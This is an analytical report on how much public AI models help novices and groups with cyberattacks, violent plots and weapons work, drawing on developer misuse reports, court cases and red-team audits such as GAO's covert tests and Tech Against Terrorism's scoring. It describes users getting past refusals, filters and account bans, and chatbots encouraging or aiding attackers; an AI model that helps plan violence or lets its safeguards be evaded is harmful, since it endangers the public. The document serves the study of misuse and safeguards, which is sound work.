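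A more experienced Brazilian user, whom Talos rated as a junior-to-intermediate security worker, had a model run a password attack that tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding a match. Some of his work may have been legitimate. Skilled users did far better. One group built a system of agents that could carry out an entire attack unattended, and used it successfully against a series of targets, mostly in South-East Asia.

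Anthropic's researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and gave each a risk score. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's September report goes further and says that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

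The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Guru and colleagues' score combines the user's apparent intentions, the model's ability to help and the actual or potential harm. A beginner who asks for help with something very dangerous can score highly without achieving it. Talos looked at the software people ended up with and whether it worked. Talos's approach is more relevant to how much harm an individual can do, although it relies on descriptions of selected cases rather than a count.

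In Anthropic's study, Claude graded users' skill from their requests and use of tools. If the grades were often wrong, the correlation would look weaker than it is. But the OALABS case shows that people with little skill can sometimes succeed. Most likely, agents have made weakly defended targets accessible to beginners, while experts still get much more from the same models.

Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This could mean that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the rise may not reflect a change among everyone who misuses Claude.

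Most users in the study were still preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

### Entry without income

Several of these attackers broke into a large number of organisations, but the public accounts contain little evidence that they made money.

| Case | Who did it | What they entered | What followed |
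|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, 2026 | One person or a very small group | More than 600 devices | Signs of preparation for ransom demands |
| OALABS case | One man with little skill | 14 companies | No sign that he sold the data or demanded money |
| French-speaking hacktivist | One person | At least 14 of 42 targets | Published personal data for political reasons |
| October 2026 | One hacker | Websites of more than 100 companies | Extent of data theft unclear |

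TechRadar reports that OALABS found no evidence of sales or extortion, but many clues to the attacker's identity and location. AI had helped him break in, but had not made him good at hiding or at making money from stolen data. He may not have planned to profit, or he may have made money that left no trace in the logs.

Talos confirmed payments to one criminal, who had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The criminal used AI to manage servers, but the logs do not show that AI was used to create or run the hijacking software, so not all of the criminal's income can be counted as uplift from AI.

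In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used generative AI to create a program resembling ransomware. A court can test evidence more thoroughly than a company does in a blog post, but this conviction was for making the program and does not establish that he could have used it in a successful attack.

Young people without formal training could do serious damage before AI models could help them, so an AI-assisted attack by a teenager is not automatically evidence of uplift. In 2023 a British jury found that two teenagers from the group Lapsus$ had taken part in attacks on companies including Nvidia and Uber. The attacks took place in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The teenagers were unusually able and persistent, and relied partly on deceiving employees.

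### Familiar methods and the people who can use them

Verizon, which publishes an annual study of data breaches, worked with Anthropic to compare what attackers asked Claude for with what malicious software could already do. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. GMA Network reports that Verizon concluded AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that it automated and expanded attacks that defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon warned that this conclusion might soon be out of date.

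Anthropic's September report also describes the attacks as familiar and attributes the change to lower costs. Most of the attacks rely on stolen passwords, outdated software or deceptive messages.

This is good evidence that criminals as a whole have gained few new techniques. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because a technique common among professionals can still be beyond most other people. Picking locks is an old skill, but a machine that picked them for anyone would still increase the number of possible burglars. A fair comparison for a beginner is what that person could have done with the 55 existing programs, including the time needed to find them, get them working and understand their results.

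A beginner with money can also buy stolen passwords, access to companies' networks and complete ransomware packages from other criminals. AI probably adds less for anyone willing to deal with these sellers. But a buyer can be cheated, may need an introduction and leaves a trail that the police can follow. Someone who uses an AI agent needs fewer accomplices, which may matter more to a nervous beginner than the difference in price.

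### Hidden crimes and total crimes

Published cases omit much of the cybercrime that people commit or attempt with AI. An AI developer can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and a security company is unlikely to find a criminal who protects their servers. Some victims never notice an intrusion, and others don't disclose it. If careful criminals get the most from AI, the published cases understate the harm. But they also omit most of the people who tried to commit a crime with AI and failed, so they overstate how much the typical user gains.

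The organisations that publish these reports also have interests of their own. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. A developer's misuse report can make its monitoring look good and its model look powerful, and Anthropic has long argued that AI is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. But such a report also publicises the developer's failures, since the harm was done through its product. These interests are a reason to be cautious about words like "unprecedented" and about estimates of what someone could have done without the model. They give less reason to doubt the basic facts, especially where a second organisation has checked them, as Reuters did in October.

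Crime totals avoid the problem of selected cases, but the effect of AI on them is hard to isolate. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025, according to GMA Network. Such attacks could become more common without any increase in crime. For example, if the same 1,000 attackers each made one attack a year, and the number using AI rose from 100 to 189, attacks by AI users would rise by 89% while the total stayed the same.

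The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Losses had already almost tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so the growth after 2022 alone does not show that AI caused it. The 2024 figures also predate the coding agents that did most of the work in the OALABS case, so they cannot show whether those agents have increased crime.

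## Reports of people planning violence with public models

Someone who plans physical violence with a chatbot usually asks questions and then acts away from the computer. The chat log may show what the person wanted to know, but it rarely shows what they did with the answers.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think-tank in The Hague, reviewed cases in Europe and North America in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026). The paper counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analyses twelve violent plots, looking at help with attacks rather than propaganda, and compares them with experts' assessments of how people might misuse AI. ICCT considers that AI "is quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

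The eleven plots ICCT counted over 22 months are a small part of the total. World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* says Europol's 2026 terrorism report counted 45 attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, including 22 completed and 20 foiled. Even if all eleven plots had taken place in the EU that year, they would equal about a quarter of Europol's total. The real number of plots involving chatbots could be higher, because ICCT can count only those in which someone found and disclosed the chatbot use.

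As more people use chatbots to look things up, more attackers will too, so a rising count of these cases would not show that chatbots make attackers more capable. Small Wars Journal (2025) noted an increase in such cases in 2025, but pointed out that plotters had long got practical guidance from forums, social media and messaging apps.

### Two explosions in 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army Green Beret shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that, according to police, he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to set off the explosion. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that the day before he rented the truck, he asked about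 getting and using explosives, and that experts disagreed about how much ChatGPT's role should worry people.

The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI replied that the information ChatGPT gave was already public on the internet and came with warnings against illegal activity. Both could be right, since a chatbot can save someone hours of searching without telling them anything secret.

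The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel (Carrier Management, 2025). The limited harm doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was poor, because the soldier had written that he did not want to kill anyone else. Investigators were also unsure what had set off the explosion, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's answers on that point made any difference. He was an experienced special-forces soldier, so his case is weak evidence about novices.

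On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man destroyed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, with a car bomb, killing himself and injuring others. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions from particular materials, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The department does not name the application or describe its answers.

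Prosecutors alleged that the bomber also had a human helper. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, report that the two men met on fringe internet forums. The helper allegedly sent the bomber large quantities of an ingredient, then stayed with him for two weeks and ran experiments with him in his garage. The helper died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested these allegations.

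The criminal complaint suggests that the men could have managed without a chatbot. According to The Blaze, the complaint dates the helper's first purchase to October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Federal agents also reported finding several recipes at his home, one apparently matching the bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995. The FBI told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the bomber had access to a large quantity of chemicals that anyone could buy.

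The bomber did his research with an AI chatbot three days before the helper arrived and almost four months before the attack. He may have used it to correct a mistake or gained the confidence to begin, or he may have learned only what the helper was about to explain in person. Investigators could learn more by comparing the chatbot's answers with the bomb, but they have not published a comparison.

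### A school shooting and a suspected plot

On 10 February 2026 a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 over signs of possible violent intentions. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not warrant it (CP24, 2026). OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police named her (CP24, 2026).

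Most of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from allegations. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice about mass killing, according to a summary in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). In December OpenAI lost a bid to keep the logs secret, Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

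Owen (2026), in *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, reports that court filings describe advice from ChatGPT on the day of the Tumbler Ridge attack. A lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot wrote violent stories for the shooter, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). The number of refusals means little without the number of requests ChatGPT answered, but it suggests that she kept asking after being refused.

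Probably none of the alleged advice was hard to find elsewhere. Shops, manuals and hobbyists provide general information about firearms, and earlier school attackers studied one another's crimes without chatbots. No court has decided whether ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely or more deadly. The attack also depended on guns, and a coroner's inquest will examine how the attacker got them and what part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

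OpenAI's handling of the account may have mattered more than anything ChatGPT told her. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rejected two internal recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would have informed the police under its new procedures. A warning more than seven months before the attack might have prevented it, though nobody can know what the police would have done.

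In the Montreal case, police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it, but they have not disclosed what the teenager asked, so it is not yet clear whether a chatbot gave any useful help.

### What attackers could already find

Instructions for simple weapons circulated long before chatbots. Publishers sold them in paperback in the 1970s, and extremist groups have put them online since the early days of the web. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine that anyone could download. A chatbot that repeats such instructions adds very little for someone able to follow them.

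But many people cannot follow the instructions successfully. The man who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 had received training from the Pakistani Taliban, and his device still failed to explode. A chatbot that could work out what had gone wrong would be more useful than a document. Active Site's novices had that kind of help in the laboratory, but the models of the time often gave them wrong answers.

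People have also provided this kind of help. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the researcher Rueben Dass compares chatbots with the "virtual planners" who used to guide lone attackers online. The handler who allegedly directed the Hyderabad doctor is a recent example. A human planner may know more about attacks than a chatbot will reveal, but an attacker has to find and trust the planner, who may turn out to be an undercover police officer. For someone with no such contact, it is fairer to compare a chatbot with documents and videos, and the possible uplift is larger.

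Many attacks need no technical help. On the same day as the Las Vegas explosion, a man in New Orleans planted two homemade bombs and drove a rented truck into a crowd. The bombs, which were the technically harder part of his plan, did not explode, but the truck killed 14 people. Better technical advice might have made the attack worse, but he did not need it to carry the attack out.

The same is true of stabbings and many shootings. What limits these attacks is mostly willingness, access to a weapon and the chance of being stopped. Broekaret and Clarke warn more generally against assuming that a new technology will transform terrorism just because it makes new tactics possible.

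### Planning, encouragement and secrecy

Chatbots could also contribute to violence by helping someone organise an attack, encouraging them, or taking the place of conversations with people who might report them. These effects don't depend on a model's knowledge of weapons, so tests of technical ability mostly don't measure them.

Planning help is the kind of help most likely to be useful in simple attacks. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* discusses a stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025 by an attacker who had spent months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan. The chatbot probably made these easier to write, but it is less clear that it made the stabbing easier, since a teenager with a knife can attack classmates without a written plan. The allegations about Tumbler Ridge and Montreal also mainly concern planning, while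 the questions asked in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases were largely technical.

The clearest example of a chatbot encouraging violence predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, a man with a crossbow entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. According to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), he had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it called the idea "very wise" and assured him that he would succeed. That chatbot was primitive by current standards, so encouragement does not require a frontier model.

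It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot's encouragement influenced a person or they had already decided to act. The Windsor intruder told the chatbot what he meant to do before it replied with approval. People on extremist forums have long given the same kind of approval, and the two men in the Palm Springs case met on such forums. A chatbot can also discourage someone from an attack, but lists of plots would not include that conversation, so the published cases could make chatbots look more harmful than they are on balance.

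Using a chatbot can hide an attacker's preparations from investigators, partly because someone who asks a chatbot for advice has less reason to ask a person who might go to the police. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) describes a growing number of attacks in 2025 and 2026 in which the usual methods, such as informants and social media monitoring, were poorly suited to noticing the attacker's use of AI.

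The developer can read conversations on an ordinary account. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations months before anyone died, whereas buying books or searching old forum posts would probably not have drawn attention. How much secrecy a user gains therefore depends partly on when the developer is willing to call the police.

### Why a chat log proves use but not uplift

A complete chat log records what someone asked, when they asked it and how the model answered, but not whether they already knew the answer, believed it, or would soon have found the same information with a search engine. Audits in which investigators pose as attackers have the same limitation.

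Investigators could get closer to measuring uplift by looking at what changed after an attacker consulted a model. If an attacker had repeatedly failed to make a device work, asked a model why, followed its correction and then succeeded, that would be good evidence that the model had helped. The evidence would be stronger if the correction was not in the documents the attacker already had. Police and prosecutors have not described anything like this in the Las Vegas or Palm Springs cases.

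One could also compare how often plots succeed with and without chatbots. About half of the attacks in Europol's count were completed, so a much higher rate among plots involving chatbots might suggest uplift. ICCT's sample of twelve plots is too small for this comparison. Even if nine had ended in attacks, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The two groups would also differ in other ways. Police probably search phones and request chat records more thoroughly after a massacre than after a vague threat, which would make chatbot users look more successful. Developers' reports to the police would have the opposite effect, since they would foil some plots because the plotter had used a chatbot.

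### Weapons builders who used Claude

Organised groups can do more with technical advice than a lone attacker because they have the people and equipment to test it, but they can also lose more by trusting it. The Decoder describes interviews by the researcher Antonia Juelich with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

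Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six cases of work on conventional weapons.

| Work done with Claude | Who the users were, according to Anthropic | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets and missiles | A cell in northern Yemen | Test-fired one rocket, apparently unsuccessfully |
| A swarm of armed drones | A small team, probably freelancers, in Russia | Tested software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
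| Defence against torpedoes | Someone associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer | Wrote a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Targeting of radars and air defences | A Chinese military researcher | Built 12 versions of a software suite |
| Buying goods with military uses | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Researched suppliers and wrote purchasing documents |
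| Intelligence on foreign energy weapons | A self-described defence-intelligence editor in China | Wrote briefings for senior officials |

At least the last four users seem to have worked for governments or their suppliers. The Russian drone team is the closest to a group of private individuals. Anthropic judged that it was not a state body, although its members had ties to a university and claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. They were engineers with hardware to experiment on, so their progress is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do.

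Anthropic notes that the users who worked directly on the weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly supplied labour. The Yemeni cell used it in place of software engineers, running several copies at once with different jobs, such as writing or checking code. Without Claude, the cell would have had to recruit programmers or spend much longer on the software.

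Claude's help was a real uplift, but only for people who can build and launch a rocket. When the test flight went wrong, the cell asked Claude again within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude. Banning the cell's accounts may therefore have slowed the work without ending it. Anthropic has since added filters for requests about weapons development and powerful explosives. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, says that improving weapons and finding targets has usually required highly trained people. In the team's tests, models have steadily improved at simulated versions of both tasks, so smaller groups may in time need fewer experts.

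### Scientists with institutions behind them

The report's five biological cases involved scientists with institutional support. In some cases, businesses resold them access to Claude. All of these users got around Anthropic's ban on using Claude in their countries.

One platform served dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions. Anthropic's filter blocked a funding application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days and later sent biology questions to more permissive models. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

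In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The plans were at a very early stage, and the filters restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, most of it clerical.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, wrote a complete funding application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The filter did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The application could have saved an experienced scientist days of work, but someone with no laboratory could do almost nothing with it.

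The last two cases involved work on toxins and venoms, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep known weapons of mass destruction away from novices, not to block specialists' new research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody.

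Anthropic is most concerned that scientists linked to hostile states routinely evade its controls for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of those states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases shows anyone producing a weapon.

The absence of novices from these cases is only weak evidence that novices aren't trying. Anthropic considers openly stated malicious intent a sign that a user is unsophisticated, and its models would probably refuse a novice who asked outright for help with a known biological weapon. A report on the company's most notable cases would probably leave out such attempts, even if many people had made them.

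## Ordinary accounts, vetted access and open models compared

Researchers who measure uplift often switch off the safeguards that ordinary account holders face. Active Site did this in its laboratory, Anthropic in its planning trials and AISI on Zero Energy. The public product may help an unvetted person much less, depending on which parts of a harmful project its safeguards block and whether a persistent user can get past them.

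### How much help the safeguards leave

Safeguards can remove much of the uplift without blocking every step. Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and an unrestricted model adds ten percentage points to each. The chance of completing the task rises from about 3.1% to 7.8%. If safeguards stop the model from helping with two of the steps, the chance rises only to 5.4%, so the safeguards remove about half of the uplift.

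In biology, filters are likely to allow help with ordinary laboratory work, because blocking it would also block students and medical researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology. A novice could therefore probably get a public model's help with growing cells, the task on which LLMs seemed to help most in Active Site's trial. The model would be much less likely to help the novice make a virus.

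A blocked user can sometimes still get an answer. TechYes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos* (2026), a repost of a Verge article, reports that 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's tests ran without falling back on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the other 5%, the user could still consult that weaker model.

Few studies have measured how much help models still give with safeguards on, and their results differ widely. On SecureBio's test about evading DNA suppliers' checks, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request once OpenAI's production safeguards were on. In RAND's hacking trial, refusals slowed people down but did not reliably stop them, and the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues rarely mentioned trouble with safeguards. Those two trials used models from 2025, when safeguards were looser.

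Even a very good filter can fail against someone who keeps trying. In June 2026 a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter Anthropic then added blocks more than 99% of attempts to exploit that weakness. If a filter missed one attempt in 100 and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Account bans help partly because they limit the number of attempts.

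An attacker can also choose among companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, estimates that the cost of reliably defeating a model's safeguards differs more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For the two best-protected models, FAR.AI found no general method that cost less than about $14,000. That would deter many private individuals, but only if every comparable model were as well protected.

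### Four attack plans for Congress

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested public AI products in the spring of 2026. With experts' advice, it chose two scenarios: a bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four most used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), two to each scenario.

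GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four platforms produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Each plan named a method and specific places, and both bomb plans included an exact date and time. In every test, the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these safeguards each time. The report labels the platforms only A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product wrote which plan.

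GAO completed the report in October. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) covered the report's release on 18 November. All four companies sent written comments. Their officials generally told GAO they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms.

GAO's investigation is the best evidence so far that a determined person can get a public model to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the investigators were professionals who could consult experts. GAO describes its methods for getting around the safeguards as common, but notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

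The plans also seem to have been more than plausible-sounding text. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. It also asked experts which parts it could safely test, so some parts remain untested, presumably including the most dangerous ones.

GAO did not ask anyone to spend 12 hours making a plan with a search engine, so the test can't show how much the platforms added. They may have added fairly little to planning an attack on the grid. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut off power to about 45,000 customers. A model might help an attacker choose a more damaging target, but attackers don't need AI for the basic idea. The bomb plans involve more technical knowledge, so a model could add more to them.

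The suspensions may protect the public less than they appear to, because someone who loses an account can often open another and a ban does not by itself involve the police. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, states that OpenAI suspended accounts over such requests but did not notify the authorities.

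### Scoring models on terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has run two larger audits. The first, in July 2026, counted harmful answers, and the second, in October, counted models that failed.

For the July audit reported in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent each request once, in English, and did not follow up refusals. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

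This audit is unusually relevant to uplift because it compared the models' answers with web search results. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's detailed account of the method, the researchers used software to run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information by more than a set margin. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

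For the other six of those 15 models, the extra material apparently wasn't accurate or practical enough to act on. A model can break its rules and still be wrong, and the audit's definition of uplift excludes confident but wrong answers. Even when an answer was accurate, nobody tried to use it or checked whether a novice could.

The one-third figure is also a poor estimate of what people get from the most popular products. Most of the models were open-weight, and some were small. Two had their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests, whereas Claude ranked among the safest models. However, a real user could ask again after a refusal. Compliance with requests for the same technical content ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the wording, so a single refusal is weak evidence of what a persistent user would eventually get.

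Refusal rates also varied by subject, from about 80% of requests about explosives to about a third of those about knives, guns and improvised chemical weapons. A search engine is a better substitute for a model on knives than on explosives, so some of this leniency may do little harm.

The October audit covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". A model that gave such an answer to one in 200 requests on these subjects, on average, would have a 63% chance of failing a test with 200 of them.

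This strict rule is defensible, since an attacker may need only one answer. But a model fails whether it answers every request or only one, so the failure rate isn't the chance that a model will help with a given request.

*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the sample included models with their safeguards removed, all of which failed. This also makes the headline harder to interpret. If there were 40 such models (an invented figure), they would account for about half of the failures, and the failure rate for unmodified models would be about 42%, which is still high.

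Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 after someone removed them. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms prohibit illegal or malicious use. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and removing its safeguards made it comply with harmful requests but did not add to its knowledge. A frontier model that scored 85 could still be far more useful to an attacker than Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards.

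Journalists have found similar lapses in consumer chatbots. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports on an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Snapchat's chatbot refused in 54% of exchanges but gave usable information in some of the others. Biosecurity experts also gave the New York Times transcripts in which public chatbots described how to obtain and spread dangerous agents. The companies replied that the information was not enough to cause real-world harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Both sides could be right, because experts know what to ask and a novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

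Together, these audits are strong evidence that safeguards don't reliably keep harmful text from ordinary users. They don't show how much of the uplift from an unrestricted model ordinary users still get, because none of the audits measured what people did with the answers.

### What approved users get

AI developers have responded to the limits of safeguards partly by checking who their users are. The largest schemes cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

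From April 2026, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. In June it released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to everyone. *Behold Mythos!*, which compares the two models, lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable alone. Since November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme for their field. Anthropic describes both programmes as recently expanded.

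OpenAI opened its scheme to more people earlier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was shifting its emphasis from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and gave vetted users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Individuals as well as organisations can apply to OpenAI for vetted access. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may ask about an applicant's organisation, security skills and planned defensive work, and for information that helps verify their identity and trustworthiness. Approval is not automatic, and the level of access depends on the answers.

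OpenAI's Daybreak programme provides the more powerful tools. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that only the higher tier includes the more advanced model. OpenAI introduced the latest of these models in November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model finds exploitable flaws, confirms that they are real and helps to fix them. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets, and monitors it for misuse.

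| | Ordinary account | Vetted access | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Almost anyone | Applicants whom the developer approves | Anyone with suitable hardware or a host |
| Safeguards on dangerous subjects | Strictest | Looser in the approved field | Removable |
| Can the developer see how people use it? | Usually | Usually | Not on private hardware |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |

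The companies differ in how much ability approval adds. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so they should perform about equally on harmless tasks. They differ when Fable refuses or falls back on a weaker model. OpenAI has given its cyber models additional training and describes GPT-6 Cyber as better at finding and fixing flaws, so its vetted users may get a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

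Neither company has published a trial in which similar people attempted the same dangerous task with the public and restricted versions. The closest evidence is SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards. It shows a very large difference, but only on one narrow task, with the model working alone and a tester who did not try to get past the refusals. The difference for a real person could fall almost anywhere between that result and GAO's.

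The evidence is clearer on what a skilled user could do with the unrestricted version. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Because the flaw was already public, the test measures how quickly an attacker could exploit organisations that are slow to install updates. A vetted security team could use the same ability to find out which of its own computers need attention first.

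### The floor that open models set

Strict safeguards on closed models can't reduce what people get from an open-weight model. An unvetted person can use either, so the danger depends on the more helpful of the two. In an invented example, 10 in 100 people could complete a harmful task with a search engine, 13 with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, and 20 with an unrestricted frontier model. Perfect safeguards on the frontier model would lower the success rate from 20% to 13%, which is still above the 10% for a search engine.

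The size of this floor depends on how far open-weight models trail the most capable models. The best recent evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the online version on a simulated 32-step attack. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software flaws.

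In April, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's own 32-step range, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. If Kimi K3 faced the same test under similar conditions, an open-weight model in July did about as well as one of the best public closed models had done three months earlier. Kimi K3 was still behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations in April.

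A gap of several months can matter a lot when models are improving this fast. On Zero Energy, one generation of OpenAI's models failed every time and the next succeeded every time. An open-weight model as capable as the earlier generation would probably fail there too, but it could be good enough to attack the badly protected firewalls and websites that many real attackers choose.

The consultancy Booz Allen forecast that most of the models it ranked would match Mythos's hacking ability within six months. It released the report alongside a product for stopping autonomous attacks, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* advises readers to keep that in mind. The forecast could be right, but Booz Allen has a commercial interest in making the threat look close.

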